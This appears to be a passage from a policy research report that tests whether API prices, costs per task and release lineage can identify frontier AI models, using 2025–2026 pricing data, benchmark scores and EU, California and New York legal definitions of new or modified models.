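A better argument for the price rule does not depend on model size. Customers pay for capability, so a company that charges $10/$50 for a model no better than its rivals' $4/$20 models will lose business until it cuts the price or improves the model. High margins are then much less of a problem for the rule, because the price tracks what customers will pay and the cost of serving the model hardly matters. If this is right, price and capability should also be correlated among models that compete at the same time, and there is some evidence that they are. *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog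 circuits, found that the cost of running a model was correlated with its score even among recent models, although the most expensive models did not score highest.

The argument from demand also has limits. Competition takes time to affect prices, so they are least informative just after a rival's release. It also doesn't push down the prices of old models, which a developer may keep offering for the few customers who still depend on them. In September 2026, o1 still cost $60 per million output tokens, more than GPT-6 Astra, although it was about 20 points behind the leader on the ECI.

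### Same headline price, different bill

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 for input and $50 for output, so a rule based only on these two prices must treat them alike. But cached input costs $0.25 for Fable 5.1 and $1 for Astra. This difference matters for programs that work through a long task in many steps, because they send the same text repeatedly.

A blended price takes this into account. If s_f, s_c and s_o are the shares of fresh input, cached input and output in all tokens, and p_f, p_c and p_o are their prices, then

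blended price = s_f × p_f + s_c × p_c + s_o × p_o

If 98% of tokens are input, and 90% of that input is cached, then 9.8% of all tokens are fresh input, 88.2% are cached input and 2% are output. At those shares, Fable 5.1 costs $0.98 + $0.22 + $1.00 = $2.20 per million tokens, and Astra costs $0.98 + $0.88 + $1.00 = $2.86, which is 30% more.

Those shares are a reasonable assumption. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured the token mix for agents that fix bugs in existing software, running on the Kimi K3 model at low and at maximum reasoning effort. The table applies those figures to the prices of Fable 5.1 and Astra and adds an invented case with no caching.

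| Use | Fresh / cached / output | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed mix | 9.8% / 88.2% / 2.0% | $2.20 | $2.86 |
| Coding agent, low effort | 6.6% / 89.9% / 3.6% | $2.68 | $3.36 |
| Coding agent, maximum effort | 3.1% / 94.4% / 2.5% | $1.80 | $2.50 |
| Single questions, no caching | 80% / 0% / 20% | $18.00 | $18.00 |

The mix changes either model's blended price far more than the choice of model does. A cut-off in blended dollars is therefore meaningless without a fixed mix. For example, a cut-off of $2.60 admits both models at low effort and neither at maximum effort.

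Cheaper caching reduces a coding agent's total bill by less than it reduces the price of cached input. Fable 5.1 cut that price by 75% compared with Fable 5, and Woolf estimates that this saves coding agents 70–75%, because cached input makes up 96–99% of the tokens they use. But the bill also depends on output tokens, which cost 50 times as much as cached ones on Fable 5. Even with 98% cached input, 1% fresh input and 1% output, the saving would be about 47%. With the assumed mix, it is 23%.

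The formula also leaves out some charges. Both developers charge $12.50 per million tokens to store text in the cache for a short time, which would add at most 25 cents to each blended price in the assumed mix. Astra's surcharge on long requests makes more difference. According to *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026), Astra's input and cache prices double and its output price rises by half when a request exceeds 272,000 input tokens. Anthropic's recent models have no such surcharge. For long requests with the same mix, Astra's blended price is $5.22, well over twice that of Fable 5.1.

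### Why tokens are not a common unit

All these comparisons ignore differences between models' tokens, which arise partly because each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) ran ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text and counted the characters per token. The highest and lowest counts differed by 20–50% for most kinds of text, including essays and computer code, and by 100% for numbers and emojis. If one model fits 50% more characters into a token than another and both have the same price per token, reading the same document costs 50% more with the second model.

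Other languages can make the gap wider. Aun and colleagues calculate the ratio of the number of tokens a text takes in a given language to the number it takes in a reference language. For Tamil, their figures imply that this ratio differs about fivefold between tokenizers.

A developer can also change the tokenizer while leaving the price alone. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5/$25, the same as Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* warned that the same input could take up to about 1.35 times as many tokens. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison counted 7,335 tokens in the model's own system prompt (the standing instructions that Anthropic gives it), 1.46 times the 5,039 counted for Opus 4.6. For this text, the unchanged price of $5 was equivalent to about $7.28 per million of the old tokens. One prompt is a tiny sample, but it shows that the cost of processing the same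 text can rise by almost half while the list price stays the same.

The total price of some tasks may still have fallen. Anthropic also reported that, on its internal coding test, Opus 4.7 used tokens more efficiently than Opus 4.6 at every effort level, even though it tended to think longer at the higher levels. Because the price per token stayed the same, a rule based on list prices would not reflect either this possible saving or the higher price of reading a given text.

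Models differ much more in how many tokens they use to do a job than in how they tokenize text. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the same nine sets of tasks to eight reasoning models. They compared every pair of models on every set, using the sum of input and output prices as each model's list price. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more to run. In a later version of the paper, which covers 12 sets of tasks, the share is 32%.

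Chen and colleagues give the example of a competition problem about the odds of winning a lottery. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved it in much the same way, and both got the right answer. GPT-5.2 produced 1,023 output tokens at $14 per million, which cost 1.4 cents. Gemini 3 Flash produced 12,335 at $3 per million, which cost 3.7 cents. Nearly all the extra tokens were reasoning. When the researchers left out the charge for reasoning, the average number of reversals per set of tasks fell from 6.1 to 1.8.

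These results are a serious problem for anyone who budgets from list prices. They are somewhat less damaging to the price rule, which only requires expensive tokens to come from capable models and can hold even if cheap tokens lead to large bills. But they undermine the idea that the list price measures what customers pay for capability. If customers care about the cost of finished work, a developer can charge more per token for a model that writes less, and the higher price will then reflect the model's shorter output as much as its ability.

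### Cost per task as an alternative

A natural alternative to the price per token is the cost per task, which is the total charge for a fixed set of jobs divided by the number of jobs. This accounts for differences in tokenizers, caching and verbosity, which all affect the total charge. If models fail at different rates, dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate gives the cost per solved task. For example, a model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time costs 20 cents per solved task.

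In *Razavi-Bench*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score and wrote about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer as Gemini 4 Argon. The two models have the same price per token, so only cost per task reflects this difference. But ranking by cost per task would have put recent Claude Fable and Opus models above Carbon, because they cost more than twice as much on the same questions, even though they did not beat its score.

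A high cost per task isn't a reliable sign of a frontier model, since the model may be tackling problems that others can't or taking ten pages to solve an easy one. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues ran each model at a single reasoning setting and analyzed cost separately from quality, so some reversals may come from the choice of setting. Even with the setting fixed, Chen and colleagues found that the amount of reasoning could differ by a factor of up to 9.7 between repeated runs of the same query.

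A rule based on cost per task also lacks the main advantage of a price rule, because someone has to run the tasks first. Once they have marked the answers, they have the model's scores and can apply a capability rule directly.

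## Models that the price rule puts in the wrong group

A price rule can wrongly count a weak but expensive model as a frontier model, or leave out a strong but cheap one. OpenAI released an example of each in 2025.

### GPT-4.5: a high price without the scores

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Its input price was five times that of o1, the company's leading reasoning model, and its prices were 15 to 30 times those of GPT-4o (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*). Every version of the price rule would have counted GPT-4.5 as a frontier model.

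At least at first, OpenAI itself held that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model, but it is OpenAI's largest LLM" (OpenAI, 2025). It wrote this in the model's system card, which reports its safety tests, and gave the reason that GPT-4.5 did worse on most preparedness evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities, than o1, o3-mini and deep research, OpenAI's tool for researching a question on the web. In hacking exercises with 12 attempts at each problem, GPT-4.5 solved 53% of the high-school problems, 16% of the college ones and 2% of the professional ones. METR, an outside evaluator, ran quick tests of how well it could work on its own, and the results fell between those of GPT-4o and o1.

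OpenAI deleted the sentence within hours, for reasons Kahn described as unclear. The model's scores did not change, so anyone who relied on the company's own label would have reclassified the model that evening without knowing why.

In Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, the researcher Nathan Lambert argued that GPT-4.5 was still a frontier model, mainly because it was the biggest model the public had been able to test. Lambert guessed that it had about 600 billion active parameters, compared with about 200 billion for GPT-4 and perhaps as few as 60 billion for GPT-4o, and that OpenAI had trained it with roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4. The extra size brought some benefits. On PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people, GPT-4.5 got 78% right, while o1 got 55% and GPT-4o 28%. But Lambert found it middling at code and not worth paying extra for.

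Lambert's main argument supports a compute criterion, which GPT-4.5 easily meets. Capability rules give mixed results. GPT-4.5 scored about five points below o1 on the ECI, so it set no overall record. But o1 was less than three months old, and GPT-4.5 outscored every model released before o1, so a rule that allows a three-month lag would count it as frontier. GPT-4.5 was fairly close to the frontier, which makes it a milder false positive than the deleted sentence suggests. Even so, a rule that ranks models by price would have put it far ahead of o1, which did better on most of OpenAI's tests.

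### GPT-5: the best scores at a low price

GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and set a record on the ECI. Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, cost $15 and $75. OpenAI's o1 cost twelve times as much as GPT-5 for input and scored seven points lower on the ECI.

Du's cut-off for a "flagship", more than $5 per million input tokens, excludes GPT-5, which costs $1.25. An absolute cut-off low enough to include GPT-5 would also include many small models.

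Two former OpenAI employees told Kahn that the company had meant GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5, but changed its plans when the model did not improve enough on GPT-4. Under the original plan, the model named "GPT-5" would have been worse than the GPT-5 that OpenAI released, and its input price would have been sixty times as high.

### Prices from June to December 2026

OpenAI's prices rose again after GPT-5. OpenAI lists GPT-5.3 at $1.75/$14 on its rate card for business customers. GPT-5.5 cost $5/$30 when it came out in April 2026, twice as much as GPT-5.4, according to gentic.news' *OpenAI GPT-5.5 Pricing Doubles to $5/$30 per 1M Tokens*. GPT-5.6 Sol started at the same price in June. Anthropic had meanwhile cut the price of its Opus line from $15/$75 to $5/$25. The table shows what happened next, based mostly on the timeline Woolf compiled in October.

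| Date in 2026 | Model | List price | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5/$30 | same as GPT-5.5 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1/$6 | new tier |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | $5/$25 | same as earlier Opus models |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20/$1.20 | 80% cut |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4/$20 | promotional cut |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | $10/$50 | new tier |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | $2/$10 | half the promotional price |
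| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10/$0.50 | half the price or less |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4/$20 | 20% below Opus 5 |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2/$10 | cached input halved |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8/$40 | 20% below Fable 5.1 |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8/$40 | 20% below GPT-6 Astra |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2/$10 | no change |

The output price of OpenAI's main model went from $10 to $30 and back to $10 in about thirteen months. The models got better throughout, so the price was almost useless as a measure of their capability.

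Woolf lists no changes in October. The November figures come from Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, and from Willison. Willison adds that the price of cached input fell from $1 for GPT-6 Astra to $0.40 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These last two cuts are a problem for the $10/$50 cut-off. In September it picked out Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the two companies' most expensive general models. By November 17 both had better successors at $8/$40, so the rule no longer counted either company's newest top model as a frontier model. Prices had also been falling across the market, so a fixed dollar figure goes out of date quickly. Woolf cites data from Vercel, which passes customers' requests on to many different models, showing that the average cost per token in October was 43.3% of its April level.

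### GPT-6.1 Sol

Woolf calls GPT-6 Sol "a dud performancewise". OpenAI replaced it after a week, on September 29, with GPT-6.1 Sol. Woolf used both GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and judged them comparable. GPT-6.1 Sol cost a fifth as much as Astra for fresh input and output, and a tenth as much for cached input. With the mix of tokens assumed in the previous section, its blended price was $0.48 per million tokens, about a sixth of Astra's $2.86.

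OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* made much the same judgment, but only for coding agents, computer use and professional work. Independent test results mostly support this. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) put GPT-6.1 Sol one point below Astra on its Intelligence Index, at $0.72 per task compared with $3.26 for Astra. On the firm's index for coding agents, GPT-6.1 Sol was two points below Astra at "max" effort. At the next setting down, it was one point above Astra for less than 15% of the cost.

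In October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the Intelligence Index, with harder tests and more private questions. Astra scored 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55, so Astra's lead was slightly larger than before. The best model from any company other than OpenAI and Anthropic, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 50. It would be odd to draw the edge of the frontier between 57 and 55 when the next large gap comes below 55.

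GPT-6.1 Sol scored four points higher than GPT-6 Sol in September, but both cost $2/$10, so no cut-off based on input and output prices can count the better one as a frontier model and exclude the other. Their blended prices do differ, but the better model has the lower one because its cached input is cheaper.

### The three versions applied

We need a second rule to check a price rule against. In the next table, a model counts as frontier if it scored within three points of the best model available at its release. The scores come from the ECI for models up to August 2026 and from the Artificial Analysis index for later ones. This standard is rough because a point does not mean the same thing on both indexes.

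The three price rules are an absolute cut-off of $10/$50, a relative cut-off at half the highest price on the market, and each developer's most expensive tier. The relative and top-tier rules cover only the newest model in each tier and exclude "pro" versions such as o1-pro. Otherwise, old or unusual models would determine which other models qualify.

| Model | Price at release | Points behind the best | $10/$50 cut-off | Half the highest price | Most expensive tier |
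|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | $75/$150 | about 5 | wrongly in | wrongly in | wrongly in |
| GPT-5 | $1.25/$10 | 0 | wrongly out | wrongly out | in |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1/$6 | about 6 | out | out | out |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5/$25 | 1 | wrongly out | in | wrongly out |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10/$50 | 1 | in | in | in |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4/$20 | 0 | wrongly out | wrongly out | wrongly out |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2/$10 | over 5 | out | out | out |
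| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2/$10 | 3 | wrongly out | wrongly out | wrongly out |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8/$40 | 0 | wrongly out | in | in |

The absolute cut-off misclassifies six of the nine models, and the other two rules misclassify four each. Most of the models were included because they are hard to classify, so these counts don't show how often the rules fail in general. The direction of the errors is more informative. Except for GPT-4.5, every error leaves out a frontier model.

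Some of the errors depend on the capability standard used. GPT-6.1 Sol is exactly three points behind, so a two-point margin would turn all three errors involving it into correct answers. A time-lag rule would do the same for GPT-4.5. But GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 led their respective indexes at release, so any sensible capability rule would include them.

Astra's entries in the table also depend on when the scores were taken. Astra tied with GPT-5.6 Sol at launch but was six points ahead by the end of September, probably because Artificial Analysis had revised its index. The table uses the October scores. The launch scores that Willison reported put Astra five points behind Fable 5.1, and with those scores it would be a false positive under all three rules.

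GPT-5.6 Sol is missing from the table because these scores leave it unclear whether it is a frontier model. However, its price change shows how fragile the relative rule is. At $5/$30, its input price was exactly half that of Claude Fable 5, so it passed. After the August promotion, it cost $4/$20 and failed, although the model had not changed. Claude Opus 5 also passes exactly at the threshold.

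A lower absolute cut-off of $4/$20 would do better on these nine models, misclassifying only GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. But that cut-off was chosen with the correct groups already known, and a price cut of a few percent would put Opus 5.5 in the wrong group too.

Ranking by cost per task would fix the grouping of Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* ranks the model first of 212 on the index. The model writes so many tokens that it costs $5.98 per task, well above Astra's $3.26. But the same ranking would misplace GPT-6.1 Sol even further. It costs $0.72 per task, so it would rank below GPT-6 Sol at $1.05 and GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.99, even though it outscores both.

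### Why price and capability came apart

GPT-4.5 is the only one of these models that the price rule misclassifies because of sheer size. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, it was the best model available and very expensive, at $30/$60 for the basic version. Developers then improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more data, so price, size and capability rose together. Reasoning models weakened that connection, because training a model to reason can add a great deal of capability without adding parameters. Customers who used GPT-4.5 paid for a very large network that lacked the reasoning training behind o1's best results. Kahn reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned at the launch that it "isn't a reasoning model and won't crush benchmarks".

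The price rule wrongly leaves out some models partly because they became cheaper to serve. OpenAI gave this as the reason for the July price cuts. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten some of the low-level programs that run on the chips, which helped reduce serving costs by 20%, and that the model's experiments had made token generation over 15% more efficient. If these gains are separate and both applied in full to Luna, they would reduce its serving cost by about 30%, but its price fell by 80%. OpenAI may have made other savings that it did not quantify, accepted a lower margin, or both.

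The savings from Opus 5.5 are easier to account for. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the saving on typical work at 40% compared with Opus 5, although the list price fell by only 20%. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) gives two further causes, a cut in the price of cached input from $0.50 to $0.20 and the model's use of fewer tokens per task. With the same assumed mix as before, the price changes alone save 32%. The model would then need to use about 11% fewer tokens to reach 40%, which seems plausible.

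Competition probably explains much of the rest. Axios links the July cuts to pressure from cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download. Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. OpenAI and Anthropic also seem to respond to each other's prices. On November 9 Anthropic began selling Fable 5.2 for 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) calls this a price war. Eight days later OpenAI matched the new price exactly.

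This weakens the argument that competition makes price track capability. A company can cut its price when a rival has a better model, as that argument predicts, but it can also match a rival's price even if its own model is worse. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 both cost $8/$40, yet Willison found Astra slightly behind Fable on various benchmarks.

Promotional prices are a smaller problem because a rule can exclude them, as long as people can identify them. OpenAI's promotional August price for GPT-5.6 Sol was valid until at least November 21, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a notice on the company's developer forum. Other cases are less clear. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 in June at a temporary $2/$10, then made the price permanent in August. Google's introductory rates for Gemini 4 Argon were instead due to rise to $4/$20 on December 1, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic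 Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026). A rule that excludes introductory offers would have left Sonnet 5 without a usable price for its first six weeks.

### What can still be said for price

An advantage of the price rule is that the price is public on the first day. This helped during the limited preview of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI held at the US government's request, as Willison recorded. The prices were public while most outside testers still had to wait. The advantage is often smaller because test results come out soon after launch. Artificial Analysis published its results for GPT-6.1 Sol on the day of release, and the software directory TrustList recorded a leading score of 65 for Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index one day after the launch. But early scores can shift within weeks, as Astra's did, while the launch price stays on record.

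The more interesting defense of the price rule is that, within one developer's range on one date, the more expensive tier is the more capable one. The developer knows its own models better than anyone else does and has little reason to charge more for the worse of two. OpenAI's range mostly fits. GPT-5.6 Terra cost more than Luna and scored higher on the ECI, and GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of GPT-6 Sol. Even GPT-6.1 Sol was just behind Astra on the main index. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra the company's "new frontier model" and recommends Sol for everyday work, which matches the order of their prices.

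GPT-4.5 is an obvious exception because its input price was five times that of o1. Anthropic's models provided another from September 22 to November 9, when Opus 5.5 cost 60% less than Fable 5.1 but did better on most published measures. Anthropic called Opus 5.5 "the new leading model". In late September, even Sonnet 5.5, from the tier below Opus, reached second place on the Artificial Analysis index, so Fable 5.1 was at best tied for second.

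Price stopped matching the order of the tiers because Anthropic updated them at different times. Opus 5.5 was the first model of a new family, while Fable 5.1 belonged to the old one. For seven weeks that autumn, anyone who used price to pick Anthropic's best general model would have picked the wrong one. Once Fable 5.2 came out, the most expensive tier was ahead again. Price is therefore a reasonable guide to the order of tiers just after a developer has updated all of them, but at other times someone has to check whether a cheaper tier has moved ahead.

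## Release lineage: when one model succeeds another

A lineage rule passes frontier status from a model to its successor. Anyone can apply it on release day, and price cuts like those of November 2026 don't affect it. But "successor" has at least four meanings, and they often refer to different models.

### Four meanings of "successor"

- New settings: the developer runs the same weights (another word for parameters) in a different way, for instance with more computation per answer.
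- Further training: the developer goes back to the same base model and trains it again.
- Same tier: a new model takes the old one's place in the developer's range, whatever base model it comes from.
- Product replacement: the developer moves people who used the old model to the new one.

A pair of models can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

| Pair | New settings | Further training | Same tier | Product replacement |
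|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking → gpt-5-thinking-pro | yes | no | no | no |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | no | yes | no | no |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → Claude Opus 4.6 | no | unknown | yes | no |
| GPT-4o → gpt-5-thinking | no | unknown | no | for hard questions |

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gpt-5-thinking-pro is gpt-5-thinking with a setting that does more computation in parallel. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests for the pro version, because it considered gpt-5-thinking's results a good guide. DeepSeek made R1 from V3's base model but offered V3 and R1 side by side. LinkML's *FrontierModelEnum*, a draft registry of AI models, lists them separately as "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner". It also lists Claude Opus 4.5 as active after three newer Opus models, so a new model in a tier need not replace the old one.

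The last pair in the table reflects how ChatGPT uses GPT-5. A router sends most questions to a fast model, gpt-5-main, and harder ones to gpt-5-thinking. Someone who used GPT-4o for every question would now get answers from gpt-5-thinking on the hard ones, although OpenAI presents a different model as GPT-4o's successor.

### The two parents of GPT-5

The "model progressions" table in OpenAI's system card pairs each GPT-5 model with an older one. This report adds the last column, in which "fast" means a model that answers without reasoning first.

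| Previous model | GPT-5 model | Type |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | fast → fast |
| GPT-4o-mini | gpt-5-main-mini | fast → fast |
| o3 | gpt-5-thinking | reasoning → reasoning |
| o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | reasoning → reasoning |
| GPT-4.1-nano | gpt-5-thinking-nano | fast → reasoning |
| o3-pro | gpt-5-thinking-pro | reasoning → reasoning |

Before GPT-5, OpenAI had two series, one with GPT names and one of reasoning models with names that began with "o". Both continue in GPT-5, so "the predecessor of GPT-5" could mean GPT-4o or o3. The smallest GPT-5 model is a reasoning model, but it replaced a fast model from the GPT series. The six new names cover only five sets of weights, because gpt-5-thinking-pro has none of its own.

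GPT-4.5 does not appear in the table, although OpenAI had reportedly once meant it to be GPT-5. OpenAI writes only that it "can be helpful to think of" the new models as successors, and it uses the pairs mainly to choose which models to compare in its safety tests. The card describes the training data and reinforcement learning but not which base models OpenAI started from. The table therefore gives evidence about tiers and product replacement but almost none about shared weights.

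The choice of predecessor can change whether GPT-5 looks like an improvement. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4o got 44% right and o3 got 54%, while gpt-5-main got 46% and gpt-5-thinking got 55%. OpenAI pairs GPT-4o with gpt-5-main and o3 with gpt-5-thinking, which gives gains of two points and one point. Comparing GPT-4o with gpt-5-thinking instead gives a gain of 11 points, and comparing o3 with gpt-5-main gives a loss of eight.

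Even in OpenAI's own pairings, the successor wasn't better at everything. In answers to typical ChatGPT questions, gpt-5-main had a 26% lower rate of false claims than GPT-4o, but it was significantly worse at refusing requests for threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered slightly fewer questions correctly than o4-mini (22% against 24%), but its rate of wrong answers fell from 75% to 26% because it declined to answer much more often.

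### Do Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.8 share a base model?

The price section's estimate of Anthropic's serving costs relied on a guess that Opus 4.8 and Opus 4 came from the same base model. Anthropic has not confirmed this, and outsiders disagree about it.

Price and speed provide one argument against the guess. Opus 3, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 all cost $15/$75, but the versions from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 cost $5/$25. Opus 4.5 was also faster than Opus 4. A new, smaller base model would explain both changes.

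The reply is that Anthropic may have changed the hardware instead. On this account, it designed Opus 4 for Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra, a system of 64 closely linked chips with enough shared memory to hold a very large model. Amazon was still installing these systems during 2025, so Anthropic had to run Opus 4 and 4.1 on equipment that suited them poorly, which made them slow and expensive. By Opus 4.5, Anthropic had enough of the new systems to serve the same base model faster and at a lower price.

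The other argument against a shared base model is that Anthropic changed the tokenizer between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A language model's first layer turns each token into a list of numbers, and its last layer turns numbers back into probabilities for the next token. Both layers depend on the tokenizer's list of possible tokens, so a developer can't swap in a new list and expect the old weights to work.

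But a developer could replace those two layers, retrain them along with perhaps a few of their neighbors, and keep the rest of the network. Models that can read images are a partial precedent. Developers have built many of them by attaching an image encoder to a network trained only on text, and the middle layers can process the new kind of input. Anthropic might have had a reason to do this with Opus 4.7. If it wanted to train Opus on the outputs of its larger Mythos model, a shared tokenizer would have made that easier. The person who suggested this wasn't sure how well the method works or whether it is worth the effort.

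There is also some evidence for a shared base model. Opus 5 was much better than Opus 4.8 at the same price. A jump of that size is easier to explain if Opus 4.8 still used an old base model and Opus 5 used a new one, but better post-training could have had the same effect.

The price and speed objection applies to the step from Opus 4.1 to 4.5, and the tokenizer objection to the step from 4.6 to 4.7. Opus 4.8 shares a base model with Opus 4 only if the base model stayed the same at both steps. The replies to these objections show only that this is possible. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that the base model stayed the same at each step, and treats the steps as independent, should give the whole claim only 49%.

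Outsiders can settle some of the facts relevant to this dispute by counting tokens, which is how they know the tokenizer changed, looking up prices and timing answers. If Opus 4.1, which Anthropic still sells, became as fast as Opus 4.5, that would support the hardware explanation. Continued slowness would prove little, because Anthropic may have left it on old machines.

A model's knowledge cutoff is another clue. LinkML's registry lists August 31, 2025 for GPT-5.4 and December 1, 2025 for GPT-5.5. The later date suggests new pretraining, but a developer can also keep training an old base model on newer text. Outsiders would need the weights or the developer's word to know whether two models share a base model. Anyone can download and compare the weights of models like DeepSeek's, but Anthropic keeps the weights of Opus secret.

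### Descent by distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). The student can acquire many of the teacher's abilities without inheriting any of its weights.

Suppose a company downloads a small model from Alibaba and trains it on answers from DeepSeek's best model. Alibaba's model is the ancestor by weights, but most of what makes the new model interesting came from DeepSeek's model. If the company sells it as version 3 of its own assistant, version 2 is the ancestor by tier and by product replacement. Opus 5 may have a similarly mixed ancestry. One outside guess is that Anthropic gave it a new base model and distilled it from Mythos 5. If that is right, Opus 5 succeeded Opus 4.8 in the Opus range but learned much of its skill from a model in a higher tier.

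Distillation is also a matter of degree. A developer can train a student almost entirely on a teacher's answers or add a few thousand of them to a much larger dataset. The public web now contains a lot of text written by AI models, so most new models have probably been trained on some output from their competitors' older ones. If any amount of training on outputs counted as descent, nearly every new model would descend from GPT-4. A usable rule would need to set a minimum share of training data that comes from the teacher, but outsiders usually can't measure that share.

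### When a modified model is legally new

Lawmakers have had to decide when a changed model becomes a new one, because new models bring new duties. In Europe, the answer depends on who makes the change. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act, a model's life begins with the large pretraining run and includes whatever the same company does to it afterwards, before or after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes the original provider's later work as "never a new model".

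For a developer's own releases, the European rule therefore roughly follows the further-training relation. V3 and R1 count as one model under it, despite the large gap between their scores. Whether Opus 4 and Opus 4.8 are one model or two depends on the dispute that outsiders can't settle. The EU's AI Office is better placed to settle it, because providers must give it documents on a model's architecture and training on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

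A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. An outsider would need about 10^24 FLOP to turn V3 into a new model under this rule. If the outsider can't find or estimate the original compute, the guidelines use a third of a legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 otherwise. The lower figure was about 3 × 10^21 in the spring 2025 draft, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, so the Commission raised it roughly tenfold within months.

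The Commission chose a third because it expects a modification that large to change a model significantly, and it accepts that few modifications currently reach that threshold. But smaller modifications can matter too, since Heim and Koessler's figures suggest that work after pretraining can add a lot of capability with little compute. The rule also seems to let changes accumulate. If three companies in turn each add a fifth of the previous model's compute, none of them exceeds the threshold, but the final model has used 73% more training compute than the original.

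In a study for the Commission's research center, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues argue that there is "no objective and meaningful choice" of the point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. They suggest measuring how much its behavior has changed. An evaluator could compare the two models' scores across many abilities, or their answers to individual questions. Comparing answers can reveal changes that scores miss, because two models that each get 70 of 100 questions right may have as few as 40 correct answers in common.

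The researchers deliberately left the threshold to policymakers. They compare the problem to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks are replaced. A developer could likewise rewrite all of a model's software for new chips without changing how it behaves. Outsiders can use the researchers' approach because they can test behavior without seeing the weights. But it measures resemblance rather than descent, and two models from unrelated companies may resemble each other more than V3 resembles R1.

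The European guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission, which can now impose fines, bases its enforcement on the guidelines. It plans to revise them as the technology changes, so question writers should cite a dated version.

California's law, in force since January 1, 2026, counts the operations used for later training and other material modifications along with those used for pretraining. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that later training can therefore push a model over the 10^26 threshold even if pretraining did not. Suppose a developer makes two products from a base model that took 9 × 10^25 operations. If it spends 5 × 10^24 on fine-tuning one and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning for the other, only the second is a frontier model under California's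 law. Under the European guidelines, both would be the same model.

New York copied California's definition almost word for word in an amendment that the governor signed on March 27, 2026. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to publish a report for each new frontier model and for each "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must also publish their own method for deciding when a modification is substantial, so New York leaves much of that decision to the companies.

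The amendment also removed a rule about distillation. Under the original New York State Senate text, a model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. The rule applied only to models distilled from one that had passed the main compute and cost thresholds, so it would not have covered a model distilled from another distilled model. The text also defined distillation narrowly, as using a larger model to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A company could have argued that its model fell outside this definition because it was nearly as large as the original or noticeably less capable.

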